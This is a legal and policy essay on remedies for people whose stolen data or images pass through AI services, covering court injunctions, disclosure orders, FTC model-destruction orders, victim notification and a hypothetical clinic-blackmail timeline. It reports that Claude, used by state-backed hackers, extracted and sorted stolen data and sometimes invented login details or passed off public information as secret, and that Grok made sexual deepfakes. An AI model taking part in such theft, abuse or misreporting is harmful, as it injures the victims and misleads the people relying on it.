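Ofcom said it couldn't investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. In Ruiz's case, its investigation could cover the post on X but not the private chat. The ICO's investigation suits her other two copies better, since data-protection law applies to a stored photograph even if no one has published it.

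On 8 January the Commission also ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order preserves evidence of what the company knew, but it could delay the deletion of any victims' pictures in those records.

Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The man in Ruiz's case could therefore commit an offence in the private chat, before he posted anything. The offence gives the police a reason to ask for the chat, but it doesn't give Ruiz a 48-hour right to have it deleted. British law on sexual images of children resembles American law in that possessing them is a crime, even if they are computer-made images that look like photographs.

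## Court orders to hand over or delete stolen data, and to destroy models

The blackmailer probably took more from the clinic than patient records, perhaps including its contract with a laboratory and the source code of its booking system. These files contain little or no personal data, so data-protection rights won't get them back. The clinic would have to ask a court for an order under the law of confidential information.

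### Confidential files and trade secrets

In Ireland and England, someone who learns that information they hold is confidential can owe a duty not to use or disclose it, even if they never signed anything. The provider may owe the clinic nothing while it doesn't know that the laboratory contract is in the blackmailer's chat. That changes once the clinic writes to tell the provider that a thief put the contract there and gives enough detail to find it.

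Trade-secret law covers less. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder took reasonable steps to protect it. The source code could qualify, unless the clinic left it on a server with no password. Pasting the code into a private chat probably doesn't end its secrecy, because few people can see the chat, but publishing it on a leak site might.

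The directive lets courts order the destruction of files that contain a trade secret. A court can award money instead if the company had no reason to know that the secret was stolen, destruction would do it disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably compensate the owner. A provider could hardly use this exception to keep a chat log, which takes almost no effort to delete. It would have a much better argument if the clinic wanted it to destroy a trained model.

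### An injunction against unknown hackers

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), found a ransomware note on its computer system. It didn't know who the hackers were. Six days later, Mr Justice Kevin Cross granted it an injunction against "persons unknown" and called the hacking a "particularly heinous form of blackmail", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *HSE secures injunctions over stolen data* (2021).

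The High Court (2021) barred the hackers and "any other person having notice" of the order from selling, processing, publishing, sharing or possessing the stolen data. It ordered anyone with notice who held the data to hand over all of it immediately. Anyone with notice could ask the court to change or cancel the order if they gave the HSE's lawyers four days' warning. The court let the HSE notify the hackers through an online link and gave the hackers 42 days to respond.

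Extortionists are unlikely to obey an injunction, but newspapers and technology companies usually do. The Financial Times had obtained some of the stolen data from a confidential source, whom it refused to name. When it received a copy of the order, it gave the material to the HSE's security advisers, who found that someone had uploaded the documents to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for viruses and lets subscribers download files that others have uploaded.

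### The files on VirusTotal

VirusTotal had about 27 of the HSE's files, including patient correspondence, meeting minutes and corporate documents. After the HSE contacted VirusTotal's operator, Chronicle, the company deleted them on 25 May, five days after the injunction. This did not remove the copies that subscribers had already downloaded. The Irish Examiner's *IT firms ordered to hand over details of those who downloaded information* reports 23 downloads, while an earlier report, The Irish Times' *HSE seeks court orders to help identify those who accessed stolen files*, gives the figure as 23 subscribers.

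The HSE asked who these people were. Chronicle said it wanted to help but, for data-protection reasons, couldn't reveal subscribers' details without a court order. The HSE applied for a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 English case, which requires an innocent company that got mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose information about it. The court first heard the application on 25 June 2021, and a site that tracks data breaches reported the application that day in *HSE seeks order to help find who uploaded or downloaded files stolen* (Dissent, 2021).

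Mr Justice Senan Allen granted the order the following Tuesday. The Irish Times' *Orders granted requiring Google owned firms to provide detail of identities* reported that Chronicle and its American parent company had to supply what they held on the uploaders and downloaders, such as email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and physical addresses. Neither company opposed the order. No judge had to order Chronicle to delete anything, so the case is better authority for disclosure than for deletion.

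### What the clinic could do with the same orders

An Irish clinic could get an injunction like the HSE's and send it to the AI provider. The order's ban on possessing stolen data would cover the laboratory contract, the source code and the patient records, and nobody would have to decide whether the provider was a controller. The duty to hand the data over might help the clinic more than deletion would, because the returned records would show which patients to warn. If the provider needed to keep a sealed copy for the police, it could ask the court to vary the order.

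The HSE also got its injunction in six days, sooner than most logs expire. If the clinic did the same, it would have its injunction on day 51, and the Gemini API's log of the day 3 upload would expire on day 58. A small clinic may find it harder than a national health service to get to court that fast.

Irish courts apply four conditions before ordering disclosure, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). The applicant needs a good, arguable case that somebody wronged it. The company must have been mixed up in the wrongdoing, it must be likely to hold the information needed to pursue the wrongdoer, and the demand on it must not be disproportionate. An AI provider whose model ranked patients by what they would pay for silence was more closely involved in the blackmail than a virus scanner that only stored the files.

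The provider would normally disclose an account name, contact details and internet addresses. These may be false, or may belong to a business whose API key the blackmailer stole. In that second case, the clinic would at least learn of another company that might hold its records.

A 2026 Irish ruling may help the clinic get the prompt itself. Ireland's health-care inspectorate wanted unedited undercover footage of two nursing homes, which the broadcaster RTÉ wouldn't hand over without a court order. The High Court ordered disclosure and held that such orders can go beyond naming a wrongdoer where the information is the "missing piece of the jigsaw". It said this should be exceptional, and gave great weight to the inspectorate's public role. A clinic trying to warn patients has a decent argument by analogy, stronger than that of a manufacturer seeking chats about its stolen designs.

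The HSE's success also depended on VirusTotal storing whole files and being able to look each one up by its fingerprint. The blackmailer may have pasted only parts of the clinic's files, or the model may have rewritten them. The HSE also knew where to look because the Financial Times' copies led there. The clinic could send its injunction to every large AI company, which would cost little, but a judge is unlikely to punish a company for keeping text that it genuinely tried to find and couldn't.

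The effect of a court order also depends on where the provider is based. Chronicle had an Irish company that the HSE could take to court alongside its American parent. An American provider with no Irish business could ignore an Irish injunction unless an American court enforced it. American federal injunctions generally bind outsiders only if they know of the order and are acting together with the defendant. An unwitting provider isn't acting with the defendant, so the clinic would probably have to make the provider a party to an American case.

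### The FTC's orders to destroy models

None of these orders against hackers and VirusTotal dealt with a trained model. The main precedents for destroying one come from the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Under a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, the FTC makes a company give up the data it wrongly obtained and the algorithms it built with that data. It first did so in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

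| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It used customers' photographs to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, and kept pictures from deactivated accounts | Those pictures, and any model built with users' biometric data | 30 days for the pictures, 90 for the models |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without parents' permission | The data, unless parents later agreed, and algorithms built with it | 90 days for the algorithms |
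| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain used face recognition in its shops without adequate safeguards | Photographs and videos from the system, and models derived from them | 45 days |

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data, however little of that data was used, and to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum could keep material that a court or law required it to preserve, but it had to describe what it kept and why, destroy it within 30 days of the duty ending, and swear to that as well. FTC staff could inspect its records and interview its employees. A clinic would be much better off with terms like these than with only a provider's assurance.

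WW and Kurbo also paid a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC (2022) alleged that they had kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it. The settlement barred them from keeping such data for more than a year after a child last used the app.

The FTC's complaint alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition technology produced more false matches in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify every other company that had received the pictures or models, tell each one to delete them, and demand written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt. The clinic's patients would need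 a similar order if a provider had passed their records to reviewers or hosting companies.

All three companies agreed to settle, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose these terms on a company that contested them. The FTC acts for the public, and a victim cannot make it open a case.

### A remedy out of favour

The FTC has become less willing to demand deletion since 2025. On 30 March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The settlement required no deletion, and neither did a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said on the day of the OkCupid settlement that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme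 measures", but that all options remained available.

The FTC is also reviewing old orders that might burden AI development. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026). That order hadn't required Rytr to destroy a model, but a company under a destruction order could now reasonably ask the FTC to cancel it.

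At least one recent case still required the deletion of data alone. The toy maker Apitor had to delete data about its Android users unless it told parents and got their consent, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of anything, deleted its copies anyway. It certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had erased three million OkCupid photographs, and told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had deleted the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The episode shows that public pressure can get a model deleted without an order, but the deletion came about twelve years after the transfer. Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

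### Powers in Europe and South Korea

European data-protection authorities can, as a last resort, order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. The EDPB adds that national rules can go further. Italy's data-protection code, for instance, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules. In practice, European authorities had focused on the underlying data rather than on models, according to a 2025 opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These rules cover personal data, so they don't help the clinic with its source code.

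The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That power is for enforcing the Act's own rules, and victims of data theft can't invoke it.

South Korea's privacy regulator has gone further than Europe's. Kakao Pay, a payment company, sent the data of about 40 million users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay used it to score how likely each customer was to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. In January 2025 the regulator fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model (PIPC, 2025). A Seoul court upheld the fine in June 2026 (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*), but that case didn't concern the order against Alipay.

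Alipay's position resembles an AI provider's in that both receive data from someone who had no right to pass it on. But Alipay had specified what data it wanted and built the whole model from that data, whereas an AI provider doesn't ask for stolen patient records.

### One stolen file in a model used by millions

If the provider had trained its main model on the blackmailer's chat, a court order that copied the words "in whole or in part" from the Everalbum order would require it to destroy a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one file.

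The clinic's lawyers could defend such a rule as a deterrent. If the worst a provider faces is having to add a filter, it has an incentive to train first and deal with complaints later. Compensation may not change that, because a single patient's claim is tiny compared with the provider's revenue. The lawyers could also point out that an innocent buyer of a stolen painting usually has to give it back, however much they paid.

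Unlike returning a stolen painting to its owner, destroying the model would return nothing to the clinic. The provider also gained almost nothing from the file. If the clinic's records came to eight million words and the model trained on ten trillion, the records made up less than a millionth of the training data. By contrast, Everalbum's and Alipay's models existed because of the data those companies had wrongly used. Destroying the provider's model would also hurt its users, including doctors and patients, and the company would need weeks of computing to replace it.

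Such a rule would also give criminals a new way to extort AI companies. Anyone who could slip one stolen file into a training set could threaten to get the model destroyed, and blackmailers might get more money from an AI company than from a clinic.

A court would almost certainly refuse to destroy the model in these circumstances. It could order the provider to delete the chat and any copies made for training, leave them out of future models, and test whether the current model can reproduce the records. The New York Times' lawsuit, which asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles, may show how American judges treat a much larger claim.

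The provider's position would be much worse if it started training on the chat after the clinic had reported the theft. It could no longer claim to be innocent, and a judge might reasonably make it pay for retraining. The judge could still order less than the destruction of everything, for example if the provider had used the chat only in fine-tuning and could redo only that stage.

Destroying a model that the blackmailer had made would be easy to justify. Some providers let customers fine-tune a private version of a model on files they upload. If the blackmailer had used the clinic's files to train one to write convincing letters in its doctors' style, that version would exist because of the stolen data. The provider could delete it without affecting any other customer.

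## What providers could be required to do for victims

A victim has to know which company holds the data before using a court order or a data-protection request. The provider often learns of the crime before the victim does. Before it bans a blackmailer, its investigators may read a chat containing a clinic's letterhead and a draft ransom note, which shows them whose records the blackmailer has.

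### Whom the companies tell now

Anthropic has notified some victims of an attack that used its AI. In mid-September 2025 it detected hackers, who it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of these, and Claude extracted private data and sorted it by its value to spies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts, worked with the authorities and "notified affected entities as appropriate". Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many organisations it notified, or whether anybody warned the people whose data was stolen.

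In September 2026, Anthropic said it had also worked with victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. Its other accounts are less clear about contact with victims. In its summary of the August 2025 extortion case, Anthropic didn't mention contacting the 17 organisations. They would have known about the theft from the ransom notes, but not necessarily that some of their data was on Anthropic's servers.

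People may not know they are under surveillance. In one case from the September 2026 report, a user linked to the Chinese police got Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and monitoring of their movements. In another, an Iranian unit used Claude to pick out 39 opposition accounts. Anthropic banned the users and shared intelligence with partners and authorities where appropriate, but the report doesn't say whether anyone warned the people named.

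After a tip from WhatsApp led it to a scam operation in Cambodia, OpenAI shared warning signs with industry partners and the authorities, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) says Google disables malicious accounts and works with law enforcement when appropriate. Google also warned the maker of a system-administration tool that criminals were planning to exploit an unknown flaw in it, although it doesn't think they had used Gemini. Security researchers have long had an accepted procedure for reporting software flaws to the affected companies, but not for reporting stolen records in a prompt.

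Microsoft usually says in its threat reports that it directly notifies customers whom state-backed hackers have targeted. In 2024 it also promised to tell other AI companies when it found criminals misusing their services. Neither commitment includes notifying a clinic that isn't a Microsoft customer.

Providers can reach victims quickly when they have an email address on file. When malware let hackers take over some Claude accounts in 2026, Anthropic signed the users out, removed their saved payment cards, refunded fraudulent charges and emailed them, according to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026).

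### Whether the law requires a warning

Breach-notification laws generally put the duty on the organisation that lost the data. In Washington State, that organisation must tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering the breach, and also tell the attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office. The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach that poses a risk to people, and requires it to tell those people without undue delay if the risk is high. The clinic has to tell the patients when the blackmailer pastes their list into a chatbot, because the breach happened at the clinic and not at the provider.

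Washington's attorney general has proposed requiring organisations that use AI to tell residents if an AI agent accesses their personal information without authorisation, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. In the clinic's case, however, the blackmailer was the one using the AI.

Article 14 of the GDPR comes closer. A controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes must tell that person, normally within a month, and say where the data came from. If the provider is a controller of its safety logs, it could owe Maria Holm a letter by about day 33. It doesn't have to tell her if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of keeping the data. A provider that has never looked at the chat can easily rely on these exceptions, but the excuse is weaker if a provider's investigators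 have read the chat and know that the clinic could pass on a warning.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so extortion with patients' records might count. But the definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that ranks patients on request hasn't obviously malfunctioned. Even if the provider had to report the case, the Act doesn't require the provider to tell the patients.

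American law may discourage providers from warning victims. The Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can disclose the contents of their customers' communications. It has exceptions for reports to NCMEC and for some disclosures to the police, but none specifically for crime victims. It is unsettled whether the Act covers AI chats, since providers use them for more than storage and processing. A new duty to warn victims should therefore include an explicit exception to the Act.

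### A duty to tell victims

Breach notification is the obvious model for a duty to tell victims. Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If each account required letters to three organisations, Anthropic would send about 2,500 letters a year, which a company of its size could easily afford.

Writing to individuals would be much harder. In one case in the September 2026 report, Russian hackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. It would make more sense for the provider to tell the organisation that lost the data, which has people's addresses and can warn them. If the organisation did nothing, the law could require the provider to contact people directly or tell a regulator.

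This wouldn't help Elena Ruiz, whose former partner used Grok to make a sexual image from her holiday photograph. The photograph may not show her name, and using face recognition to identify her would further invade her privacy. The provider could notify her only if the chat named her or she contacted it herself.

Warning a victim can also do harm. It might alert the criminal before the police are ready, so the police should be able to ask for a short delay. A letter to one of the ten Chinese citizens could put that person in danger if the authorities intercepted it. In such cases the provider might do better to work through a trusted human-rights group.

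False alarms are another problem. In the 2025 espionage case, Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. An investigator should check that the stolen data is real before warning an organisation. But if a provider's duty begins only when its staff recognise a victim, the provider has a reason not to look closely. The law could prevent this by requiring providers to make a reasonable effort to identify the victim whenever they ban an account for extortion.

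### Requests from people without accounts

The Take It Down Act already requires online platforms to act on requests from people without accounts. A similar rule for stolen data could require a provider to accept a crime report with a sample of the records and a likely upload date, then search for the records and seal any matches within 48 hours.

This would cost far more than ordinary deletion, which software can do by account. OpenAI received about 752,000 deletion requests in 2024. If victims sent it 1% as many, and each request took three hours of staff time, the work would occupy about 13 full-time employees. OpenAI could afford that, but a small company hosting open-weight models might struggle. Such companies could share a search service or pay a larger company to run one.

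The main objection is that the provider would have to search other people's conversations, even if the search covered only a narrow date range and a small sample. People could also submit false reports to get a rival's account suspended. The provider should therefore be able to seal a copy of the chat without suspending the account, and should take further action only after someone has reviewed the chat.

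### Sealing the evidence, then erasing it

The one-year rule for child-abuse reports is a good model for keeping evidence. The provider would seal one copy of the blackmailer's chat and delete the others. Encrypted storage for one chat costs almost nothing. Most of the expense would come from managing the keys and asking the police whether they still needed the copy.

Safety teams have a reason to resist erasing records, because banned users come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. Old records help investigators recognise someone who returns under a new name, but investigators don't need the patients' diagnoses to do this.

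A fixed time limit on storage would be simpler to enforce than a promise to erase the data when nobody needs it. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would generally limit the storage of chat logs to two years, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill, based on a model law from three consumer and privacy groups, was still in committee in November. Two years is already the maximum for a flagged Claude chat, so the bill would not help the clinic. A rule requiring the provider to ask the police every six months whether they still need the evidence, and to erase it if they don't, could help more.

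### Training and copies at other companies

The New Jersey bill would also restrict the use of chat logs for training. A stricter rule would ban providers from training any model, including safety classifiers, on material they know or suspect is stolen, unless they first replace the victims' details with invented ones. Providers would need to wait before training on new chats, and to record which training sets contain each chat. Developers of safety classifiers could object that invented details might make the examples less realistic. That may be true of the wording of patients' notes, but the blackmailer's instructions would stay the same.

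The rule would have to cover companies the victim has never heard of. Anthropic's September 2026 report says the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its own users' conversations and replayed them through Claude to make training data. The material included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. If the blackmailer had used Xiaomi's model, Xiaomi and Anthropic could both have received the patient list.

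The GDPR's rule on telling recipients and the FTC's order against Rite Aid are models for this, but both depend on the company knowing and admitting where the data went. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Customers thought Kimi was answering them, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told them otherwise. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on Claude conversations it bought from data vendors. A victim who wrote to the original provider would have little chance of reaching a buyer like SenseTime.

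Criminals also spread their work across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. A shared clearing house could pass one request to every participating provider, as StopNCII does for sexual images. The clearing house would have to send digital fingerprints or a few record numbers instead of the clinic's files, to avoid creating another collection of patient data worth stealing. It also couldn't reach companies that refused to join.

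### Blocking and proof

Output blocking has a precedent in search engines. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove certain links from results for their name. An AI provider could similarly be required to stop its models from revealing Holm's diagnosis as soon as it confirmed that a model might have trained on the blackmailer's chat. A filter is cheap, but a company might use it as a reason to do nothing else. A law could treat blocking as a temporary measure until the provider had tested the model and removed the chat from future training.

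The sworn statement that the FTC required from Everalbum is a model for proof. The clinic could receive a similar statement listing which data stores the provider had searched, over which dates, what it had found, which companies it had told and what it was keeping. This would cost little, and an executive who signed a false statement could face personal penalties. However, an honest executive could swear only to what the search found.

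An auditor could measure how much the search misses. Suppose a regulator's testers upload 50 invented patient lists through the chat app, the API and file storage, then report them as stolen. If the provider finds 46, its search missed 8% of them. The testers should reword some lists and delete columns from others, as a criminal might. This wouldn't prove that the clinic's records were gone, but the clinic would know how much to trust a reply that the provider had found nothing. The testers need to see only the results for their own lists, which should address any objection from providers that outside auditors could see other customers' chats.

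### Compensation

Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). US senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that are misused (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A draft bill in the US House would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

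Whether these laws protect victims without accounts depends on the wording. New Jersey's bill would make providers liable for injury to "a user" even if they had taken all reasonable care. The clinic's patients never used the chatbot, so this liability would not cover them.

The best argument against strict liability is that the criminal caused the harm, and could have caused much of it with a spreadsheet. A company that had to pay for every crime on its service might also refuse many lawful requests about medical or financial records. It would be fairer to make providers pay for what they do or fail to do once they know about the theft, such as training on the chat or not warning the clinic. Paying €100 to each of 40,000 patients would cost €4 million, far more than sealing the chat in time.

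### Where the main positions differ

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) comes closest to treating AI companies like any other data controller, though it accepts that removing data from a trained model is hard. An abuse survivor wants a court to go further and make xAI destroy Grok's images.

Anthropic puts more weight on keeping evidence of misuse. Its September 2026 report says safe access to the most capable biology models will require "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention to identify misuse". xAI blames its users. Under the Hamburg data-protection commissioner's view that models contain no personal data, output filters are the main remedy left once a model has been trained.

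These positions are closer on the clinic's stored chat than they first appear. The EDPB accepts that a company can keep data it needs for a legal claim, and Anthropic doesn't need 40,000 diagnoses to recognise a blackmailer. A sealed copy with a deletion date could satisfy both. xAI can consistently say that the criminal should pay for the blackmail and still pay to clean up its own servers, because an AI provider, unlike a photocopier manufacturer, can keep copies of the stolen data for years.

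The main disagreement about cost is over who should pay when nobody can find the criminal. If providers pay, they will pass the cost on to their customers, who did nothing wrong, but otherwise it falls on the patients, who are also blameless and never chose to use the service. Providers earn money from storing and analysing what people upload, and they can spread the cost across millions of accounts. These are good reasons to make them pay for searching for the data, sealing it and warning victims, but weaker reasons to make them pay for the original theft.

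People also disagree about how much scanning is acceptable. Providers could be required to warn victims whom investigators have already identified without any new scanning, while searching for one clinic's records over a few days would need some. Checking every new upload against a permanent list of stolen records would find more, but governments could demand to use that system too. Legislators could require the warnings and short searches without the permanent list, but providers would then miss uploads that nobody flags or reports.

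The dispute over proof is the hardest to settle. A sworn statement may be enough to show that a provider deleted a stored chat, especially if auditors test how the provider searched for it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a leading commercial model has forgotten someone. Requiring proof of forgetting could lead companies to keep old models and training data longer, while accepting a promise would make it easy for them to do nothing. The safest rule is to prevent training on the victim's data, since a provider can prove much more easily that it never trained on the data than that a model has forgotten it.

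### The clinic under these duties

Suppose all the proposed duties apply. The provider takes ten days to investigate and warn the clinic, the time Anthropic took in 2025, and waits 90 days before training on new chats.

| Day | If the provider's software flags the chat | If the software misses the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The blackmailer pastes the records and asks for a ranking | The same |
| 5 | An investigator confirms the extortion, bans the account and seals the chat | – |
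| 13 | The provider warns the clinic | – |
| 14 | The police send a preservation request; the provider tells other companies that received the data | – |
| 33 | Ordinary copies have gone | If the blackmailer deleted the chat, the records have gone |
| 45 | The clinic has known about the upload for 32 days | The clinic hears about the upload and reports it; the police send a preservation request |
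| 47 | – | The provider seals whatever it finds |
| 93 | The training pause ends and the provider leaves the chat out | The same, if it found the chat |
| 194 | The renewed police hold ends; if nobody needs the evidence, the provider erases it and signs a statement | – |
| 225 | – | The renewed police hold ends, with the same result |

The 48-hour deadline helps even when the software misses the chat. If the blackmailer used the Gemini API, Google would seal the log on day 47, 11 days before it expired. The GDPR's one-month deadline would come too late to save it.

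The warning on day 13 may help the patients more than the deletion. The provider could tell the clinic which record numbers appeared in the chat and which ten patients the model had ranked as most likely to pay. The clinic could phone those ten first, tell them what to do if the blackmailer contacts them, and ask the police to watch for the messages.

The duties would help the victim much less if the blackmailer had used a bank's stolen API key covered by zero data retention, because the provider would have no chat to seal. They also wouldn't remove a reseller's secret copy or a reviewer's screenshot.

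After the ban, the blackmailer would also still have the stolen files and could rank the same 40,000 patients again that evening, using an open-weight model on a home computer.
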